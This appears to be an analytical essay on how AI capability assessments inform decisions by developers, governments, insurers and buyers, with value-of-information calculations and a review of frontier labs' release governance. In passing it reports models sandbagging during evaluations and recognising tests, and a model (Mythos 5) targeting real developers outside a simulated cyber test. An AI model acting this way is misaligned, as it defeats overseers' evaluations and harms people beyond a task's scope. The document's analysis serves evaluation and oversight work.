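# Whose decisions give AI capability assessments their value

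## What AI capability assessments are and who reads them

An AI capability assessment consists of one or more tests of what an AI model can do, together with someone's interpretation of the results. Developers run such tests before releasing a model, governments run them to find out what the newest models would let an attacker do, and ordinary companies run them to see whether a model can take over a piece of work. Much of the literature calls this "capability evaluation", a term that Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) apply to anything from mathematical reasoning to deception in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. They also observe that test designers tend to follow existing practice, which may not match what decision-makers need to know. Any mismatch matters because an assessment is useful only to the extent that it can change what someone does.

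One result from December 2026 had several kinds of reader. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and set OpenAI's models to break into it. UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that these two models succeeded in every completed run without human help.

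A developer who had that result before launch could hold the model back, or release it with stricter filters on hacking requests. A minister could pay for better defences in hospitals and power companies. A cyber insurer could raise its premiums or exclude losses from automated attacks. A company considering buying the model could limit what it can reach on the company's network, or buy it specifically to search that network for security holes.

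All four would want to know more than the headline, but not the same things. The insurer would want to know how many of its customers have networks as weak as the simulated one. The developer needs to know what happens when the safeguards are on, since they were off in this test.

### Basic terms

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or nobody controlled it, such as autonomous hacking or help with biological weapons. The same ability can also have beneficial uses, since defenders need to find holes in software too. The British government's cyber coordination centre has been exploring how to use the most advanced models to protect the public sector, according to the case study *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

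Most tests of such abilities start from benchmarks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts helped to produce for governments, defines a benchmark as a standardised, often quantitative test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow comparison between models, but once many models score near the top, the benchmark no longer separates them. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a more elaborate type of test in which experts build a network of simulated machines and the model has to chain many steps together to get through it.

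A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort (prompts, tools, computing budget) that a tester spends on getting it to show its full ability. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes methods that include rewording the prompts, training the model further on similar tasks, breaking its safeguards, and wrapping it in software that lets it search the internet or manage files. These choices can greatly change how the same model does on the same task, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, requires developers, at a minimum, to list the elicitation methods behind each evaluation.

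It follows that low scores are harder to read than high ones. If a model breaks into the network, then it can break into that network. If it fails, either it lacks the ability or the tester did not find the way to bring it out, and the score alone does not settle which. UK AISI conceded in the same early account that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the ceiling that a well-motivated attacker might. (High scores have a smaller problem of their own. A tester who tunes the prompts on the very tasks that later count towards the score will overestimate the model, so the institute keeps the two sets apart.)

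Benchmarks and ranges test the model alone, while a human-uplift study tests people. One group attempts a task with the model's help, another attempts it with, say, only an internet search, and the difference in their results is the model's contribution. This comes closest to showing whether a model helps a novice get further towards a biological weapon, which is what worries people. Uplift studies are slow and hard to design, so the AI Security Institute uses them partly to learn what level of ability should cause concern, then watches for that level with cheaper automated tests. Carro and colleagues would probably class many of these studies as "impact evaluations", which they leave out of their definition. Decision-makers use both kinds of result for the same purposes, so the narrower definition doesn't help them much.

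Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model's abilities. They consist of training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. The developer usually describes them in a system card, a document published with the model that reports tests of its abilities, behaviour and safeguards. Many safeguards work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that nobody can then withdraw all the copies or make sure that they all receive safety updates. A developer can stop selling access to a closed model after a bad test result, but a test of an open-weight model needs to happen before release to be useful.

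### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what the product allows

The Zero Energy result shows what GPT-6.2 Astra could do under particular conditions. Besides the missing safeguards, the simulated company had no security team watching, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The result does not show whether a subscriber could use the public version to break into a real firm, or whether the model would attack a network without being asked to.

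That last question is about what researchers call propensity, which is how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do. Another UK AISI exercise in 2026 happened to reveal behavior that a score for hacking skill would not have predicted. During a cyber test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 targeted real software developers outside the simulation, and one of them rejected the malicious code it had submitted, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

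The limits on a deployed product are separate from the model's capabilities and depend largely on business decisions. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, and ships it without the safety filters built into Fable 5, the sibling model on general sale. Two customers of the same company can therefore face quite different limits.

Readers differ in how much they need to know about a model's raw ability, its propensities, and the product built on it. A security agency that worries about theft of a model, or about an open-weight model with similar skills, has to plan for raw ability, because a thief would not keep the filters. A corporate buyer cares mostly about propensity and the product, because its worst fear is an agent that deletes the customer database while trying to be helpful. The developer needs to know all three, and can change the product much faster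 than the model.

In practice the categories are hard to separate, because a model's tendencies can distort the measurement of its abilities. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models performed below their real ability during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging, and report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A reader who wants to rely on a low score therefore has to consider both what the model can do and whether it tends to underperform in tests.

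### Tests that gate a release and tests for outsiders

A release gate is a rule that a developer will not release a model, or will release it only with added protection, until someone has considered a test result. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had "critical" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. It had reached this conclusion the night before, using expert judgement and a few days of internal tests.

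A test of this kind has a named decision (release, delay or add protection), a deadline set by the planned launch, and an owner, the person or committee who has to sign. The tester can ask the owner beforehand what result would change the decision. The answer is the owner's action threshold, the probability or level of danger above which they would decide differently. UK AISI says it aims to do something similar by attaching a set of tests to each dangerous level of ability and defining in advance which results would count as crossing it. Once the threshold is known, the tester can also estimate the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a result instead of before.

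The deadline also shapes the work. UK AISI's early plan had three tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they found something worrying, manual testing would take another one to two weeks, followed if needed by several weeks of expert attacks on the model and perhaps an uplift study. The plan saves time, but a false negative in the first tier means that nobody orders the better tests. The institute listed this as an open scientific question.

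One weakness of gates is that the owner usually wants to launch. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Tying a test to a clear decision with a clear owner makes the test usable, but it doesn't guarantee that the owner will use it honestly.

A test for outsiders often has no specific decision or deadline attached, and nobody responsible for acting on the result. When UK AISI published the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence authority, told organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The advice was sensible, but it went to many organisations, each with its own budget and priorities, so if most of them did nothing, it would be hard to say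 who had failed to act on the test.

Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that information is formally worth nothing if it changes nobody's actions, so there has to be some framework for what firms must do with evaluation results. This standard may be unfair to early warnings, because the tester cannot know who will eventually read them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that institutions adapt more slowly than models improve, so policymakers benefit from realistic tests of what AI agents may soon do on their own, which give institutions more time to prepare. Manheim would partly agree, since he also holds that even bad evaluations give some information and that the first data point is the most valuable.

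The two positions are compatible as long as someone uses the extra time, which is doubtful. A developer with a launch date has to make some decision, even a bad one, while a minister can nearly always wait for more evidence. There is a respectable argument for waiting, because early action may entrench a policy that does not work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A better test will not remove the dilemma unless it is relevant to something the minister could do this year.

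Without a decision to inform, testers can also measure whatever is technically interesting. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes ranking cyber evaluations by their consequences for society instead of by novelty alone, and involving policy professionals from the outset. Another option is to test a claim that the company has already made. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, observes that such tests lend themselves to yes-or-no findings, and that consumer protection law often already supplies a remedy if a commercial claim is false. A regulator can then act on the result even though the company never tied a decision to it.

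### Testers and readers

Developers do much of the testing themselves. They have the fullest access to the model and know how they trained it. Government institutes such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can bring in what their security services know about real attackers. Independent evaluators such as Irregular also test models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

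The people who use a capability assessment may not be the ones who ran the test. With Zero Energy, UK AISI ran the test, OpenAI decides what the product allows, the National Cyber Security Centre writes the advice, and system administrators decide whether to install the security updates. Details tend to get lost as results pass from one party to the next. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. A developer deciding whether to release its own model can find the missing details in the original logs, which an insurer cannot consult.

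Better reporting would help, but it would not make one test serve everyone. Auditors may need to keep their questions secret so that developers cannot train models to answer them, and then, as Manheim notes, the public and policymakers see less of the method. The main readers also differ in what they can do and in when they have to do it:

| Reader | Choices open to them | When the choice comes up |
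|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Release, delay, add safeguards, restrict who gets access | Before each launch |
| Security agencies | Warn likely targets, strengthen government systems, ask the developer for changes | Before release if they have early access, otherwise once the model is out |
| Regulators | Demand information, order changes, impose penalties | When the evidence meets a legal standard |
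| Ministers and legislators | Fund defences, create institutions, change the law | Budgets and legislative sessions |
| Export-control officials | Restrict, license or permit sales of chips and models | Rule revisions and licence applications |
| Insurers | Set a price, cap or exclude losses, decline cover | Policy renewals |
| Corporate buyers | Buy, limit the model's access, require human checks, choose another model | Purchases and model updates |
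| Public and press | Use or avoid a product, take precautions, press companies and politicians to act | No fixed date |

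## How to work out what a test result is worth to a decision

The readers in the table above can do different things with a test result, so the same result can be worth a lot to one and nothing to another. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a standard way to calculate that value. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed techniques for applying the theory of utility and subjective probability to practical sampling problems in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (2000, first published in 1961). Ronald Howard added in *Information Value Theory* (1966) that probabilities alone cannot show how much an uncertainty matters to someone, because that also depends on the consequences.

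To work out the value of a test, an analyst first names the decision-maker, lists the available actions and finds the action threshold. The analyst then estimates the probability of danger before the test (the prior) and the test's error rates, computes the gain from testing, and compares it with the test's cost and deadline. The example below follows a developer about to release a model that may be dangerous.

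### Setting up the decision

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise naming the reader and the decision before building any test, because both affect what to measure. In their example, someone has to decide whether to allow a model that might help software developers attack the critical infrastructure where they work. A useful test would be whether the model can help such an insider move between machines on the network without alerting standard security software. Testing whether it can research a target from outside has little point, because an insider already knows the target.

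The list of actions should include doing nothing, which in this example means releasing the model as it is. The developer can also release it with protection. If the model is dangerous and unprotected, the harm is 100. Protection removes that harm but costs 10 in engineering time and lost sales. (The units could be millions of dollars.) Actions need not be as drastic as stopping a launch. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of testing a single debugging task, which can show engineers what to fix even if the weakness is too rare or too mild to delay anything. Reuel and colleagues want evaluation reports to state which results would trigger which actions. This would also make it obvious when nobody had thought about how to act on the results.

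The developer should add protection whenever the probability of danger is higher than the action threshold. This threshold is the loss from acting needlessly, divided by the sum of that loss and the net gain from acting when it is necessary. Doctors have used the same calculation since the 1970s to decide when to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis, as de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) explain in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. Here, protecting a safe model wastes 10, and protecting a dangerous one saves 100 but uses 10, for a net gain of 90. The threshold is therefore 10/(10 + 90), or 0.1.

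One could also ask the developer for its threshold, but the answer may differ from the calculated one. For one form of tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues report calculated thresholds of around 2–3%, while most doctors said they would not treat below a 20–50% chance of disease. This may be because doctors mind harm from a needless treatment more than harm from a disease they left untreated. A release committee may be similarly reluctant to delay a launch for nothing, so it makes sense to ask as well as calculate, and to discuss any gap.

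The developer puts the prior at 0.2, based on earlier models and expert judgement. Its test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. In practice, these error rates are hard to estimate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that nobody can check directly whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, so testers might use a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen instead. The error rates then have to account for the difference between answering exam questions and helping someone build a weapon, and for the possibility that the testers didn't draw out the model's full ability.

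Testers often report how often an attack on a model works but not how often it produces false alarms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares an attack method that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones with another that succeeds against 90% and 85%. One failure of the first method is stronger evidence of safety than five failures of the second.

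### Computing the gain

The quantity to compute is the expected value of sample information (EVSI). "Sample" means that the information comes from an imperfect test. Written in terms of losses, as in *Value of Information*, a paper on research design, the formula is:

$$\text{EVSI} = \min_a \mathrm{E}[L(a,s)] \;-\; \sum_x P(x)\,\min_a \mathrm{E}[L(a,s)\mid x]$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s$ is the true state of the model (dangerous or safe), and $L(a,s)$ is the loss from taking that action in that state. E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The first term is the expected loss from the best action available now. To get the second term, one finds the best action after each possible test result $x$, then averages the losses, weighting each by the result's probability $P(x)$.

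Without the test, releasing the model unprotected has an expected loss of 20 (0.2 × 100). Protection costs 10, so the developer adds it.

The test is positive 26% of the time (18% from dangerous models and 8% from false alarms). A positive result raises the probability of danger to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, so the developer protects the model and takes a loss of 10. A negative result, which happens the other 74% of the time, lowers the probability to 0.02/0.74, or about 0.027. That is below the threshold of 0.1, so the developer releases the model unprotected, with an expected loss of 2.7. The average loss with the test is 0.26 × 10 + 0.74 × 2.7, or about 4.6. Without the test it is 10, so the test is worth 10 − 4.6 = 5.4.

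All of the gain comes from negative results, which let the developer skip protection that it would otherwise have added and that is probably unnecessary. Outsiders may object, because relying on the test raises the chance that a dangerous model is released unprotected from zero to 2%. The test is worth relying on in this way only if the developer counts the whole harm. A developer that counted only a tenth of it would have a threshold of 1, and no result would lead it to add protection.

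With perfect information, the developer would pay for protection only in the 20% of cases that need it, so its expected loss would be 2. Perfect information is therefore worth 8, and no test of this danger can be worth more than that to this developer.

The last step is to subtract the price of the test and the cost of waiting for its result. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, did this for two hypothetical toxicity tests of a chemical. One takes a year and costs 5,000 dollars, while the other takes five years, costs 5 million and is more precise. For a regulator who acts only when fairly sure that the risk exceeds a target, the precise test would be worth more if both gave instant results (36.7 billion dollars against 31.4 billion). After allowing for the delay, the quick test is worth more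 (28.9 billion against 23.1 billion). For a regulator who balances costs against benefits and could have acted straight away, waiting for the precise test was about 2.3 billion dollars worse than not testing, because people remained exposed in the meantime.

An AI developer may lose less by releasing the model with protection while it finishes the test than by delaying the release. It can then remove the protection if the result is negative.

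Results also go out of date. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed an AI agent that conducts job interviews and found that its reliability shifted even between logged updates. After about five weeks without a new evaluation, the uncertainty about its reliability was as large as the biggest change they had seen from an update, though they call this estimate imprecise.

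### The same test for a legislator and an insurer

Suppose a legislator reads the developer's result. The only remedy available, perhaps a licensing law, also removes the harm but costs 75, so the legislator should act only if the probability of danger is above 0.75. Without the test, the legislator does nothing and expects a loss of 20. A positive result raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.69, which is still below the threshold. The legislator does nothing whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to them, despite the large change in probability. Manheim made this point about information in general, and Zhang and Esposito prove it for a company that monitors its own product.

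Perfect information would still be worth 5 to the legislator, so a test with fewer false alarms might help. If the test still detected 90% of dangerous models but flagged fewer than 7.5% of safe ones, a positive result would be enough to justify the law. With a false alarm rate of 2%, the test would be worth 3.3.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one experiment more informative than another if it lets people do at least as well in every possible decision problem. To be best for everyone, a test would have to be more informative than every alternative in this sense. When there are only two possible states, such as dangerous and safe, the comparison depends only on the rates of the two kinds of error, according to Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

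For many pairs of tests, neither meets this standard relative to the other. Suppose a second test detects 95% of dangerous models but also flags 40% of safe ones. The developer does better with its own test. If protection cost 3 instead of 10, false alarms would matter less, and the second test would be worth about 0.5 while the developer's would be worth about 0.2. So a security agency with cheap precautions and a legislator with an expensive law could reasonably want different tests of the same ability.

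An insurer can adjust its price to any change in estimated risk, so a test result doesn't have to cross a threshold to be useful. If the insurer would have to pay for the harm, the fair premium before the test is 20, leaving aside overheads and profit. A positive result raises it to 69 and a negative one lowers it to 2.7. If the cost of a wrong price grows with the square of the error, the test removes about half of that cost. Even a bad test helps a little. One that detects 50% of dangerous models and flags 40% of safe ones would move the premium to about 24 after a positive result or 17 after a negative one, while the developer would add protection whatever the result. Real insurers also face some yes-or-no choices, such as whether to offer cover at all, and a result affects those only if it crosses a threshold.

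### When the inputs are guesses

Nobody knows that the prior is 0.2. The simplest way to see how much this matters is to keep the test the same and vary the prior:

| Probability of danger before the test | Value to the developer (protection costs 10) | Value to the legislator (law costs 75) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
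| 0.4 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

The test is worth something to the developer for any prior between about 0.012 and 0.5. Two colleagues who put the probability at 0.05 and 0.4 disagree a lot about the model, but they should both want to run the test if it costs less than 1.8. The legislator's choice is more sensitive to the prior. The test becomes useful to them at 0.25, so someone who says 0.2 and someone who says 0.3 will disagree about whether to run it. At a prior of 0.5, the test is most useful to the legislator but no longer useful to the developer, who would add protection even after a negative result.

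The detection rate is also a guess. With a prior of 0.2 and a false alarm rate of 10%, the test is worth something to the developer if it detects more than 60% of dangerous models. So the developer can be quite unsure how well its testers elicited the model's abilities and still be right to test.

The size of the harm is a bigger problem, because estimates for catastrophes can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 100, the developer's threshold would fall to 0.001. A negative result would leave the probability of danger at 0.027, still far above the threshold, so the developer should add protection without testing. The test could change this decision only if it missed fewer than about 1 in 280 dangerous models.

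Few tests of rare behaviour come near that. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 100 and an acceptable model does so for 1 in 200. With Kaur's figures, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers would lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 0.2 to about 0.02. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers it only to about 0.16, which would not change the decision even at the original threshold of 0.1.

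Some papers acknowledge that their numbers are rough. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) converts companies' safety thresholds for cyber risks into expected harm, but presents the structure of the calculation, not its dollar figures, as the central result. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) avoids the need for a point estimate by using the reported accuracy of an evaluator, such as a simulator or an automated judge, to compute the largest loss that acting on the evaluator's choice could cause. The paper warns against reading this worst case as a forecast. To decide which input to estimate better, one can compute the expected value of partial perfect information, which *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines as the most that further research on a single input could be worth.

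I think the objection succeeds against anyone who reports that a test is worth 5.4.

 It has much less force against using the calculation to find out which results would change a decision.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula covers one person making one choice from a fixed list, so it leaves out effects such as accountability. If a developer releases a model after a positive result and someone gets hurt, courts and journalists can ask why, and expecting those questions may make the developer more careful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outside assessment can also separate the checking of safety claims from commercial incentives, and reports that developers fixed problems that UK AISI and CAISI had found before release. The formula could include judges and journalists as further decision-makers with their own thresholds, but nobody can list all such decision-makers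 in advance.

The formula leaves out deterrence because it treats the probability of danger as fixed. A developer that expects a test may build a safer model. If the prospect of testing lowered that probability from 0.2 to 0.15, the legislator's expected loss would fall from 20 to 15, although the test result would still be worth nothing to them. Testing can also have the opposite effect if developers train their models to pass or the models behave differently under test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) recommends modelling evaluations as games and drawing on economists' work on monitoring.

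A result can also add actions to the list. Suppose a positive result leads to a hearing, where a witness suggests a measure that costs 20 and removes half of the harm. The measure is worth taking at any probability above 0.4, so a positive result now changes what the legislator does, and the same test is worth 3.8 to them. Political scientists call this agenda-setting. This possibility is a good reason to distrust a calculated value of zero when the calculation included only a few actions.

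Finally, tests can be worth more together than separately. One positive result leaves the legislator's probability at 0.69, but a second from an independent test would raise it to 0.95, well past the threshold. Either test by itself is worth nothing to the legislator, while the two together are worth about 3.5. Independence is a strong assumption here, since two testers who use the same weak prompts will tend to miss the same things. Repeated tests also help people notice when a danger has arrived. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models testing as a way to track danger over time, and counts both biased estimates of the danger and late detection of a crossed danger threshold as failures.

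### When more information does harm

A free test result cannot leave a lone decision-maker worse off on average, because they can always ignore it. In Blackwell's terms, any test is at least as informative as no test. The decision-maker may still be unlucky, as when a false negative leads a developer to release a dangerous model.

This guarantee covers only the decision-maker's own welfare, after subtracting the effort of finding things out, so other people can still end up worse off. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) describes a case where a free but coarse signal leads someone to investigate less. The saved effort leaves them better off overall, but the value of their final decision falls by about 18%. Similarly, a release committee could cancel an uplift study after seeing a clean benchmark result, saving itself several weeks while the public bears the added risk.

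Publishing true information can also leave a group of people worse off, as Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information*. Suppose a new model can break into the networks of one in five companies, and nobody knows which ones. Every company can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If a tester publishes the list before they buy, the exposed companies can no longer afford insurance, and the others no longer want it. No network is safer, and every company has faced the added risk of being on the list. Hirshleifer concluded that risk-averse people would pay someone who knew the answer to keep quiet until they had finished trading.

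His result depends on timing and on what people can do with the information. Publication does not take away insurance that the companies already have. If the companies on the list can repair their networks, the repairs may well be worth more than the lost insurance.

Attackers read test reports too. Suppose publishing a positive result helps them do 20 more units of damage with any model that is dangerous and unprotected. Dangerous models that test positive make up 18% of cases, so if the legislator still does nothing, publication adds 3.6 units to the expected harm. The test then has no value to the legislator and negative value for the public.

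One remedy is to tell defenders first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) studies a similar choice about access to the models themselves. It compares releasing a model to everyone with releasing it early to defenders, which leaves attackers one generation behind. It finds that welfare depends on the gap between the two sides, not on how capable the newest model is. The comparison with test results is loose, because a sentence in a report leaks more easily than a model. A tester who warns a few software maintainers can probably keep a finding quiet long enough to matter, but one who warns every hospital in the country should assume that attackers will hear about it too.

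## Testing to decide a developer's own release

The developer can act on a test result more directly than any other reader, because it can hold back its own model. Within the developer, testers produce a finding, someone writes it up, an officer or a committee gives an opinion, and an executive decides whether to launch. The test's value therefore depends on how much of the finding reaches that executive, and on whether anyone can stop a launch that the executive wants.

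### From the test team to the board

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and was still the latest version that Anthropic (2026) listed on 2 December. Under the policy, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues criticise. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether training and release go ahead. Afterwards they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who appoint some of the directors.

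The board and the trust vote on the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Both must then approve it. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's stock market filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

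At OpenAI, staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy, as OpenAI explained when it updated its rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The committee can also halt a release, according to the statement Delaware's attorney general issued when the state let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. The restructuring agreements also require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety decisions, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out.

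OpenAI's framework has two main levels. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If it reaches "Critical", the safeguards must also be in place during development. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model was at the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave this as one of two reasons for securing its research environments and expanding its monitoring. The other was a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which arose from one of OpenAI's own evaluations. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold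 and would need stronger safeguards for release.

So the finding changed what OpenAI did early enough to matter. It also led the company to start rewriting the framework, which is reasonable after a surprise but means the next model may face different rules. There is also some doubt about whether the test team still exists. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remains.

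The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework define "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The company's testers also set an alert threshold that a model is meant to reach before it reaches a critical level. A model that has reached a critical level can go on general release only after a corporate governance body accepts the safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google lists several councils that could make this decision, so an outsider cannot tell which one would make it in a given case.

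| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | A governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Who can overrule | Board and trust, when the case relies on comparison with other companies | Board's Safety and Security Committee | The framework names nobody |
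| Who is only told | Board and trust in all other cases, and at least 200 employees who see the full report | Readers of the published findings | Readers of the published findings |

A director who learns of a decision afterwards can still object and could eventually help replace the chief executive, but that is a slow way to stop a launch.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy listed levels of capability and the protections each would require, and it committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections in the first group, but security strong enough to keep state-backed thieves from stealing a model is now an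 industry recommendation.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each launch. These reports cover its released models and the riskier models that only its employees use, and they have to explain why the benefits justify the risks. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it also publishes an analysis of that model. For a riskier internal model, it has 30 days after recognising the danger to publish one, so employees could be using the model for weeks before any outsider reads about it.

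Since version 3.2, of April 2026, the trust can demand an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so heavy that readers could not judge the conclusions. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive has approved the report, although Anthropic hopes to complete reviews earlier in future.

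In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments because it would have required a sacrifice from Anthropic. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high and then justifies deployment will not have the same effect. Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will weaken their own rules without adopting the new reports, and they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them.

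Anthropic replies that the danger depends on every developer. If one company stops and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could be ruinously expensive. The commitment was never absolute either, because earlier versions let the company relax its protections if competitors did not match them. Williams and Freund find much of this persuasive, and on balance prefer the honest version to a promise that the company would not have kept.

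The point about incentives matters most here because it affects whether anyone will interpret a test honestly. If a positive result leads to a pause, the committee will find reasons to doubt the result. Milder consequences should make the committee more candid, but they also mean the company has to do less in response. Williams and Freund suggest a compromise in which the board has to approve any model above a certain level of capability. This would add little burden and give someone other than the chief executive a decision to make.

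Anthropic hopes to lead a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its good practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the broader objection that Anthropic's progress also pushes those companies to build dangerous models faster, and that its practices are still badly inadequate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that being ahead accelerates the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) nevertheless considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

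### What a release decision needs from a test

A developer should choose the capability level that would change its release decision before it sees the test results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose one that the model has not reached. Setting a level that can be tested is easier for some dangers than for others. Anthropic's threshold for ordinary chemical and biological weapons is the ability to significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use them. An uplift study can approximate that fairly directly.

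The threshold for automated research is much harder to test. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double speed it would be 81-fold. No single test of a model can detect such a doubling, so someone has to estimate the trend and then decide what caused it.

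Anthropic redefined this threshold in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July. Under the July version, steady progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Each change had a sensible explanation, and the company admits that the threshold has been hard to define. But a developer that keeps adjusting a threshold while its models approach it will struggle to convince outsiders that the threshold constrains it.

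The developer also needs strong elicitation. Anthropic aims to match the effort it expects from real attackers, but in 2024 it admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). It thought there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models.

A safety margin allows for gains in capability after a test, as developers keep improving the model and users find better ways to prompt it. From 2024, Anthropic planned a full assessment whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. On that schedule, a test needs to give warning while the model is still at least a factor of four in effective compute below the dangerous level. Anthropic's original policy had set the margin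 at a factor of six, but the company conceded in 2024 that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this and that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. It replaced the number with informal forecasts.

The developer most needs evidence that rules out danger, because the whole gain in the earlier worked example came from negative results. One benchmark score is rarely enough, so Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) builds an argument from many claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

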